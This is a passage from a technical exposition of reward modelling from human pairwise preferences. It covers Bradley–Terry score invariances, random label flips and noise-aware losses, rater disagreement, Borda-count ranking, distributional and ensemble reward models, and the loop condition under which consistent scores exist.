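The last term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by a positive number does not change an order. (Weighting the prompts by how often users send them changes nothing in the argument.)

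Conversely, suppose r and r′ rank all policies identically. Mixing two policies in some proportion mixes their expected rewards in the same proportion, under both r and r′. Plotted against expected reward under r, expected reward under r′ must therefore be a straight line with a positive slope a, so the expected value of r′ − a·r is the same for every policy. If r′ − a·r differed between two responses to some prompt, shifting probability from one to the other would change that expected value. So r′ − a·r depends only on the prompt, and it is the function b(x).

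The labels fix the scale of r but not its zero for each prompt. If r minimises the expected loss, so does r + b(x) for any b, but a·r does not unless a = 1 or all the score gaps are zero. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with one noise scale s, the score that minimises the loss is the utility divided by s, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. This has the form in the theorem, with a = 1/s, so expected score ranks policies exactly as expected utility does, even though nobody knows the zeros or the unit.

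Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model. Zhao shows that the best policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1 for each prompt. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. Multiplying the scores by a changes the best policy in the same way as dividing β by a.

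The factor a must be the same for every prompt because, when training trades a loss on one prompt for a gain on another, the result depends on the relative scale of their scores. Suppose a new policy raises the average score by 2 on the stain question and lowers it by 1 on the poem, for a total gain of 1. Tripling the poem's scores would leave the order of the poems unchanged, but the total would become 2 − 3 = −1, and the old policy would rank higher.

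Whitfill and Slocum prove that same-prompt labels without rating errors cannot settle such trade-offs. In their example, one language model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any training method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. Labels with random errors do carry information about how much better one response is than another, but converting this into importance again depends on the noise scale being equal across prompts.

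As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much hypothetical money they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They tested the idea on pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. A method trained on the stated payments chose a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases. Direct preference optimization, which applies the pairwise logistic loss to the language model without a separate reward model, did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment-based method did so 91.7% of the time and direct preference optimization 33.3%. Because the models differed on only three prompts, the experiment does not show how often such trade-offs arise when a developer trains on thousands.

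## How random error and inattention enter the score

When raters make random mistakes, each response's share of the labels moves closer to one half, which shrinks the gap between the two scores. The loss has no separate term for error, so a small gap can mean that the two responses are nearly equal or that raters judged them carelessly.

### Random flips

Suppose a rater intends to pick A with probability p, but clicks the wrong button at a rate e whichever response they prefer. The label favours A if the rater intended A and clicked correctly, or intended B and slipped:

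p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Training then recovers the log-odds of p′ instead of p. Inattention can have the same effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random for the rest. A rater who chooses at random for one pair in five has a flip rate of 0.1, since half of the random choices are right by chance.

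*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a different kind of poor rater, one with a larger noise scale, which multiplies every score gap by a number between 0 and 1. The table compares a flip rate of 0.1 with a multiplier of 0.8.

| Preference probability without error | Correct gap | Gap with 10% flips | Gap with a multiplier of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
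| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 3.68 |

The multiplier shrinks every gap by a fifth, while flips shrink wide gaps far more than narrow ones. Flips also limit the gap, however much better A is. If every rater intends to pick A, p is 1 and p′ is 1 − e, so the gap cannot exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.20 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 1.39 at 0.2.

Flips shrink score gaps unevenly, so the gaps implied by the labels are no longer additive. Suppose raters intend to pick A over B, and B over C, 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's correct gap over C is 4.39. With 10% of labels flipped, the gaps from A to B and from B to C are each 1.52 and sum to 3.03, but a direct comparison of A with C gives only 2.09. If all three comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest at gaps of 1.28, 1.28 and 2.56. The model then predicts 78% for A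 over B and for B over C, compared with 82% in the labels, and 93% for A over C, compared with 89%.

The error can change a ranking. Suppose raters never compare A with C directly, so A's 3.03 lead over C comes from comparisons of each with B. Suppose also that they compare a fourth response, D, only with C. D can score at most 2.20 above C, so it ranks below A even if it is far better than A.

Flips preserve the order within a pair as long as e is below one half. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by reversing up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference data set from Anthropic, and training reward models on the result. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap was more sensitive, halving at about 16% reversed labels in a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% in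 one with 2 billion. The formula above implies that gaps should halve with at most 25% of labels reversed, so the larger model kept wider gaps than minimizing expected loss would give. This is possible because training on a limited data set need not reach that minimum.

Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward signal almost disappeared, but reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Real errors probably concentrate on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response "much better" preferred it again three days later in 74% of cases, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

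### Close pairs and differences that are hard to see

A pair can be difficult because the responses are almost equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that takes effort to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two cases with a simple formula:

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is the one a rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much of that difference affects the choice. The default covers influences on the choice that don't depend on the true difference, such as the order of the responses or their formatting. Xing treats the formula as an approximation and motivates it with an economic theory in which people gather information only when it seems worth the effort.

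In each of the cases below, 60% of labels favour the first response, so a reward model learns the same gap of 0.41.

| Case | True difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are close | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| The second has a serious flaw that raters rarely notice | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| They are equally good, but the first looks better | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| The first is worse, but looks better | −1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

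In the second case, one answer about removing a stain might recommend a cleaning product that damages cotton. A rater who knew this would reject the answer almost every time, but the labels suggest a slight preference.

Xing proves that labels alone cannot separate these explanations. For any true values of the responses and any level of attention for each pair, setting each pair's default to its log-odds minus attention times the true difference reproduces every preference probability exactly. If defaults are ruled out, any true values that put each pair in the order most raters chose still fit, because attention can equal the log-odds divided by the true difference. The labels then show which response is better, but not by how much.

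Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise. It can eventually show which response wins more often, but that takes many labels when attention is low. With full attention, a single label on the pair with the hidden flaw would favour the better response 98% of the time. With attention at 0.1, the developer would need a majority vote of about 65 labels to be right 95% of the time.

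The developer can tell whether two answers are close in quality or raters missed a difference only by changing how raters judge the pair, or by measuring something besides their choices, such as response times. If raters choose one answer 60% of the time at first but 95% of the time when they have longer to check, they initially missed a large difference.

If attention were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the scores. Xing shows how much it can vary between people, using 31,854 judgements by 25 participants about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true differences, so they could measure how strongly each person's choices responded to them. This sensitivity varied sixfold between participants. For the smallest nonzero difference, the fitted slopes correspond to about 61% correct choices for the least sensitive participant and 94%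 for the most sensitive, leaving defaults aside. Eyesight and effort also contribute to this range, and judging text may be quite different. When attention varies between pairs of responses, the log-odds may no longer add up across pairs, in which case no set of scores fits them all.

### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters is the most common measure of noise in preference data. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison. Participants in Wu's study matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

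Agreement depends heavily on which responses raters compare. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 graduate students to compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders, and could call a tie. The two verdicts differed on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when one model wrote all the answers. Reinforcement learning resembles the single-model case, because the reward model scores many responses from the same language model.

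However, we can't infer a flip rate from an agreement rate alone. The experts' 71.4% agreement would arise if every pair had a clear winner and 17% of labels were random errors. It would also arise if nobody made errors but opinion was evenly split on 57% of pairs and unanimous on the rest. Three votes per pair can't distinguish these explanations, because about 57% of pairs would get unanimous votes under either one, close to the observed 57.8%. Four votes would help, because 12% of pairs would split two against two in the first case and 21% in the second. But an even split could still come from close responses, a hidden difference or stable disagreement between two groups of raters.

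The same paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model can predict the labels. That limit is too low if the disagreement comes from random errors on clear pairs. A model that always predicted the better response would then match 83% of individual labels, because it would make no random errors of its own.

Published agreement rates may also describe only the labels that survived filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a data set in which raters mark responses on several qualities, reports agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, κ rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included keeping only the three most similar ratings of up to five. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the pair if those still differed widely, and reported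 a κ of 0.890. By contrast, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found 0.268 in MultiPref, a data set with four judgements per pair.

Some of the increase in agreement is automatic, because any five votes between two options include at least three that match. Keeping the three most similar votes would therefore produce perfect agreement even if all five were random. Filtering can remove careless labels, but it also changes the preference probability that the reward model estimates, usually making it more extreme.

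How many labels are correct depends on the responses as well as the raters. The figure of 72.5% correct labels for same-prompt pairs assumed a standard deviation of 1 in utility and a fixed level of rater ability. Sun and colleagues let both vary, with ability as a number k that multiplies the difference in utility. The share of correct labels then depends only on k times the standard deviation. It is 67.5% when this product is 0.71, and 84.3% when it is 2.24. (The paper prints these percentages beside squared products twice as large, which fit the variance of the difference in utility but not the variance of a single utility.)

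A developer could therefore raise the share from 72.5% to 84.3% by finding raters who are 2.24 times as discerning, or by comparing responses whose utilities are 2.24 times as spread out. If such errors were the only source of disagreement, the experts' 71.4% agreement would imply that about 79% of labels were correct. The calculation assumes that large differences are easy to see, so it is too optimistic for pairs with hidden flaws.

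### Losses that allow for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate e can correct for it by replacing the predicted probability σ(d) in the loss with (1 − 2e)σ(d) + e. The loss is then lowest when σ(d) equals the original p. If 82% of labels favour A and e is 0.1, the model recovers a preference probability of 0.9 and a gap of 2.20.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, presents another correction, developed for direct preference optimization:

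corrected loss = [ (1 − e) × loss on the label − e × loss on the reversed label ] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels. But on a pair with one label, it falls without limit as the gap between the two scores widens, while the ordinary loss levels off at zero. A network flexible enough to memorise its labels could therefore keep widening the gaps.

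Both corrections are sensitive to the assumed flip rate e. The textbook suggests that 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real data, but for a pair with 82% of labels on one side, the corrected gap is 1.78 at e = 0.05, 2.20 at 0.1, 3.11 at 0.15, and infinite at 0.2.

Estimating e from the labels requires a further assumption, because an 82% share alone is consistent with any flip rate up to 18%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for error-free labels, shares of 82% for A over B, 82% for B over C and 89% for A over C imply a flip rate of 10%. But this estimate attributes every departure from the model to flips, including those caused by uneven attention or stable disagreement. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) adds that the rate is identifiable only below one half. It estimates the rate on comparisons held out from training, because estimates from the training data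 come out too low.

Noise-aware losses may offer only a modest benefit if the developer needs only a ranking. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated randomly flipped preference labels with normally distributed response features. Ordinary training already gave the features the right relative weights, so noise-aware losses could improve only the size of the gaps between scores and the predicted probabilities. As a result, methods that assumed a positive flip rate sometimes did worse than ordinary training.

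Some losses don't require the flip rate at all. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant c. If L is the expected loss without flips, the expected loss with flips is

(1 − e)L + e(c − L) = (1 − 2e)L + ec

For any e below one half, the scores that minimise L also minimise this expression. But the gap no longer estimates the log-odds. For a single pair, the expected loss is (2p − 1) times the loss on a label for A, plus a term that does not depend on the gap. The best gap is therefore the same whether p is 0.6 or 0.99, so minimising these losses identifies which response raters prefer but not how consistently they prefer it.

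Label smoothing, which Liu and colleagues list among existing responses to noisy labels, moves the reward gap in the opposite direction from a flip correction. The developer treats each label as, say, 90% for the chosen response and 10% for the other, which changes the target probability exactly as a 10% flip rate would. If 10% of the labels are already flipped, the flips shrink a correct gap of 2.20 to 1.52, and smoothing shrinks it further to 1.13. Smoothing can still be useful when each pair has one label, because it prevents the network from widening the gap indefinitely. A developer who uses it is assuming that overconfidence is a bigger problem than shrinkage.

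### Noise scales and repeated labels

Another approach is to estimate how noisy the labels are for each prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) divides the reward gap by a noise scale that depends on the prompt. As with a single noise scale, labels that record only a choice determine this ratio but don't determine the reward gap or the noise scale separately.

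The paper therefore also uses raters' statements of how strongly they prefer a response, which it converts into known reward margins. Its theorem covers an idealised model that subtracts the margin from the reward gap and then divides by the scale, with the results known exactly. The margins then determine the scale unless each response can be given a number such that every margin equals the difference between the two responses' numbers. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C don't determine the scale, because giving A, B and C the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduces them. If the margin for A over C were 1 instead, no such numbers would exist, so the margins would determine the scale.

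Most prompts in the training data had only one pair of responses, which is not enough to determine the scale, so Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict it from features of the prompt. They warn that the network's output may reflect errors in their own models as well as noise in the labels. Using the predicted scales did seem to help. According to a separate reward model, the language model trained with them won 57.7% of 800 comparisons against one trained with a constant scale, counting ties as half.

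Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response its own mean utility and spread. To determine both, they add labels for whether a response exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. If its utility is normally distributed, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the 84% were 69% instead, the standard deviation would be 2. In their experiments, the extra labels came from existing reward models or from ratings by people or language models, so the estimated spread depends on the quality of those sources.

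Repeated labels from many raters measure p directly for each pair, but Fang and colleagues note that developers commonly reduce split votes to a single majority label. If each of three independent votes favours A with probability 0.82, the majority favours A 91% of the time, and the learned gap is 2.37 instead of 1.52. The 2.37 is close to the error-free gap of 2.20 in the example with 10% flips only by coincidence, because majority voting would widen the gap in the same way if the raters had made no errors. Training on every vote preserves the original preference probability.

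Showing a rater the same pair more than once reveals how often their choice changes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, since a rater who is consistent 70% of the time could easily score 55% or 85%. The paper also points out that low consistency may come from random answering or from opinions formed on the spot, and that a rater who consistently misunderstands the task will pass the test.

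*Users as Annotators* (2025) looks for inattentive raters without repeating pairs. It shows users responses from a stronger and a weaker language model, and infers that users who pick the stronger model's responses more often are paying more attention. This adds information that ordinary labels lack, but the developer must know which model is better. The method would also count an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style as careless.

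## What one score means when raters disagree

Labels on the same pair can differ even if no rater makes a mistake, because people want different things from a response. If 60% of raters always prefer a short answer to a thorough one and 40% always prefer the thorough one, the best score gap is 0.41. The gap would be the same for a single rater who picks the short answer 60% of the time.

In the divided population, the gap depends only on what share of people prefer each answer. It would be 0.41 whether the 40% found the short answer slightly annoying or completely useless.

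*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. When a developer pools labels anonymously, the rater's identity is hidden context. The criterion the rater had in mind and random errors of judgement are also hidden context. A reward model gives each response only one score, so training has to combine the labels from all these contexts.

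### Strong preferences in a minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. Most labels favour responses that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose that information about the grant costs 80% of users 1 unit of utility, because it is a distraction, and gives the other 20% a gain of 10. The average change in utility is

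0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

If every user is certain, however, only 20% of labels favour the response with the information, so its score is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the other response. Raising the gain from 10 to 1,000 would raise the average change to 199.2 but leave the score gap at −1.39.

Random errors restore some information about how strong raters' preferences are, because raters with little at stake make more errors. The figures in the table come from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each group separately and then pooling the labels.

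| Noise scale | Majority choosing the grant information | Minority choosing it | All labels | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 0% | 100% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 1 | 27% | 100% | 42% | −0.34 |
| 5 | 45% | 88% | 54% | +0.15 |

At a noise scale of 5, the gap has the same sign as the average change in utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so averaging people's choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their utilities when those utilities are small compared with the noise. Noisier raters would therefore give this developer a better idea of average utility.

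Noise does not always help. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a response that benefits 70% of users by 1 and harms the other 30% by some larger amount. If the harm is 100, the average change is −29.3, but with a noise scale of 1, about 51% of labels still favour the response.

The paper also shows that when scores are linear in a response's features and the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed, the learned coefficients are proportional to a weighted average of the raters' own coefficients. Each rater's weight is the variance of their choice, p(1 − p), averaged over pairs, where p is the probability that they prefer the first response. The variance is 0.24 for a pair with p = 0.6 and 0.01 for a pair with p = 0.99. Under the paper's assumptions, the weight of a strong preference shrinks only in inverse proportion to its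 strength, so the rater's influence levels off. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that training ignores the raters who care most.

### The Borda theorem

When there are only two responses and raters are certain, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score. With three or more, the response that most raters prefer may not get the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to the other responses. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the eighteenth century proposed an equivalent voting rule in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival.

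The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a separate score for every response, and a developer who samples all pairs equally often. Other ways of sampling can change the order of the responses. The theorem holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters.

The proof starts from the slope of the loss for a single pair, which is σ(d) − p. The score r(a) appears in every pair that includes response a, so at the minimum these slopes must cancel out:

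Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over the other responses c

The right-hand side is a's Borda count times the number of other responses. Adding ½ to both sides, as if a had also been compared with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all the responses, including a. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. If some response always wins, the loss may have no finite minimum, but a small penalty on squared scores creates one and still ranks the responses by Borda count.

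*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the Bradley–Terry equation back to Zermelo's work on chess tournaments. Its application to human feedback is newer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers who use it this way adopt a voting rule, even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

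The rule can depart from majority opinion. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Labels favouring the first response | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has a higher Borda count. A's is 0.6, the average of 0.6 and 0.6, while B's is 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1. With C's score set to 0, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.55. These scores predict the wrong percentages for every pair, although A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, as the equation requires.

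B scores highest because no rater ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Without C, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B. Adding C reverses their order even though every rater ranks C below B.

Whether B's win is a good outcome depends on utilities that the labels don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case in which 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still has the highest Borda count, 0.65 against A's 0.60.

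Developers who reduce split votes to a majority label change the voting rule as well as the size of the gaps. Halpern and colleagues note that the scores then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In the example with 60% and 40%, A would rank first.

Their survey also describes a limit on the theorem. A real reward model scores all responses with the same weights, so it cannot adjust each score separately. A fitted model that is linear in fixed features can score one response higher even when every rater prefers the other. This happens when other comparisons, which are more numerous or have larger feature differences, outweigh the unanimous pair in the fit. These cases are constructed, so they are little evidence of how often a large network makes this mistake.

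### When the scores follow average utility

In some populations, disagreement does not distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, except for some unusual distributions. Of two responses, the one with the higher average is then more likely to beat any third response, so it has the higher Borda count.

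The grant example violates this condition. Users hardly differ in how they value the response without the information, but the value of the information is 2.2 below average for most users and 8.8 above average for the rest. The condition is likely to fail whenever people disagree mainly about particular responses, such as refusals or jokes.

Aouad and colleagues instead assume that raters' preferences are symmetric around the average, so that for every rater who favours A over B by 3 more than average, another favours it by 3 less. Most labels then favour the response with the higher average utility. The standard loss can still get the order wrong because it fits the whole set of probabilities. Their "sign estimator" therefore counts only how often the scores put a pair in the same order as the label. Like the symmetric losses for noisy labels, it does not estimate the size of the utility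 gaps.

They tested the estimator on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The learned ranking disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard loss. The angle between the learned coefficients and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error.

No method that uses only comparisons can recover the order of average utility in every population. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations comparing responses A and B. In the first, B is worth 3 more than A to half the people and 1 less to the other half, so B is better by 1 on average. In the second, B is worth 1 more to half the people and 3 less to the other half, so it is worse by 1 on average. If everyone always picks the response they value more, the labels split 50–50 in both populations. Any method must therefore give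 the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility this can cost when raters do make Bradley–Terry errors. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, the noise scale is 1/β, and each user makes one comparison. A method's "distortion" is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, in the worst possible population. For every method it is at least

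(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The minimum distortion is 1.08 at β = 1, where raters are erratic. It is 2.5 at β = 5, where a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 99.3% of the time. For large β, the minimum is about β/2, while choosing the response with the highest Borda count has a distortion of at least about β. These are worst cases, so a typical population may lose much less.

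A developer can solve this problem by asking each person to make the same comparison more than once. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) assume that each user's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise scale. Under this assumption, the developer can infer how strongly a user prefers A from how consistently they choose it. The number of repeats needed for each user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect.

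One of their estimators takes a user who picks A in w of d repeats and estimates their log-odds of picking A as H(w) − H(d − w), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Unlike the observed log-odds, this estimate is finite even if the user picks A every time. For a user who picks A with probability 0.9, the true log-odds are 2.20, and the estimate averages 1.72 with five repeats and 2.01 with ten. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats grows. The developer then averages the estimates across users.

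Existing data sets rarely contain this many repeats. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data averaged fewer than three votes per user. The method also assumes that a user's hesitation shows how strong their preference is, but a user who is certain about everything gives the same answer every time, even when they care little about it.

### A test with two objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. In the original data, a reward model could mostly infer the objective from the prompt, since the harmlessness half consisted largely of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective.

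They then trained reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small language model released in 2023. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

Besides standard reward models, they trained "distributional" ones, which output a range of possible utilities for each response. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. A cautious developer can judge a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, the value its utility falls below in only 1% of contexts.

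| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

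The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. The distributional models did slightly worse when responses were compared by their mean scores. They did better than the standard model when responses were compared by their 1st-percentile scores, which penalise responses that are good by one objective and bad by the other. However, this made them about two percentage points less accurate than the standard model.

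The distributions also revealed the mixture. The researchers calculated the share of variation in utility that comes from the response rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance models, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The version with ten values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the measure can be used to compare data sets under one type of model, but not to compare values from different types.

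This 2023 experiment shows that mixing objectives can make a reward model favour harmful responses. It is weaker evidence about ordinary disagreement, because the researchers created the conflict and did not train a chatbot with the scores.

*Diverging Preferences* examined disagreement that arose naturally. In about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters favoured opposite responses, with more than a slight preference on at least one side. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that differences over length were the most common cause, affecting 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%.

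In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should give close scores to two responses that divide raters. But even when trained on every vote, the Bradley–Terry models in this study gave these pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed. This is likely because the network has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people. Distributional models distinguished the two kinds of pair better, scoring 0.16 higher on a standard detection measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

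The impossibility result still applies when a model estimates a distribution of utilities. The models of Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a person's utilities for two responses as independent draws, and the spread they estimate depends partly on that assumption. The models are better suited to flagging responses for a developer to inspect than to measuring how much people care.

### Several reward models in place of one

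Another option is to represent the disagreement with an ensemble. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response above the other equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the three-response example, a model that ranks A, B, C with weight 0.6 and another that ranks B, C, A with weight 0.4 would match all the labels exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

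Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated one needs few models. The researchers proved that a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to achieve an average squared error of ε, and that a developer can drop members with extreme views with a limited loss of calibration. In practice, they trained the models one at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones. This method requires several votes per pair. Their four data sets averaged between 3.5 and 10 votes per pair, but in one of them the votes came from models instead of people.

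In many cases, an ensemble of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that always picks one side. This is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also do better than a model that always picks one side. On a 60–40 pair, picking the majority's side gives a squared error of 0.16, but a Bradley–Terry model can predict 0.6 and have no error. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such ensembles from single reward models with well-calibrated probabilities, which could also show where opinion is divided. An ensemble adds a set of consistent rankings. The developer can train a language model on each, then show users several answers or let them choose a model.

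The rankings in an ensemble need not belong to actual groups of people. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a second population where half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. B is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first, but an ensemble that fits the pairwise splits in one population fits them in the other too.

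### Counting heads or weighing intensities

The grant example makes a strong case for weighing how strongly people feel, since a small inconvenience to many people outvotes a large benefit to a few. Aouad and colleagues take average utility as the goal and cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to support it. But averaging requires one person's gain of 10 and another's loss of 1 to be on the same scale, and comparisons don't provide one. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who devised the grant example, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group that felt strongly enough could determine the result for everyone.

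There is also a positive case for the Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues describe as favouring compromises that few people strongly oppose. Critics object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones, which some people love and others hate. Average utility has a different weakness. It treats a response worth 2 to everyone as equal to one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest, although many people would consider the even distribution fairer.

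Counting only how many raters prefer each response also limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for a linear model of preferences, that a rater always gains by responding as if their preferences were stronger than they are. With comparisons, a rater can exaggerate only up to the point of choosing the same side every time. A stated intensity, such as the hypothetical payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected, can be exaggerated without limit unless the developer caps it.

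Raters can still manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings. In the three-response example, the 60% who rank A, B, C could report A, C, B instead. B's Borda count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would come first with 0.6.

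## When no set of scores fits the labels

In the example where 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the fitted scores predicted the wrong percentage for every pair. More labels would not have helped, because no three scores give the right percentages for all three pairs. The Bradley–Terry model can match a set of preference probabilities only if they satisfy a condition that real preferences may violate.

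### The loop condition

Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds that a label favours A over B, so that ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). Scores that reproduce every preference probability exist exactly when the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. For a loop of three responses, this means

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

If the scores fit, each term is a difference between two scores, and all the scores cancel. Xing also proves the converse when the comparisons connect all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1. We can construct the scores by giving one response a score of 0 and scoring every other response by adding up the log-odds along a path of comparisons from that response to the first. If two paths gave different totals, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero sum. So when every loop sums to zero, the choice of path makes no difference,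 and each score gap equals the log-odds for its pair.

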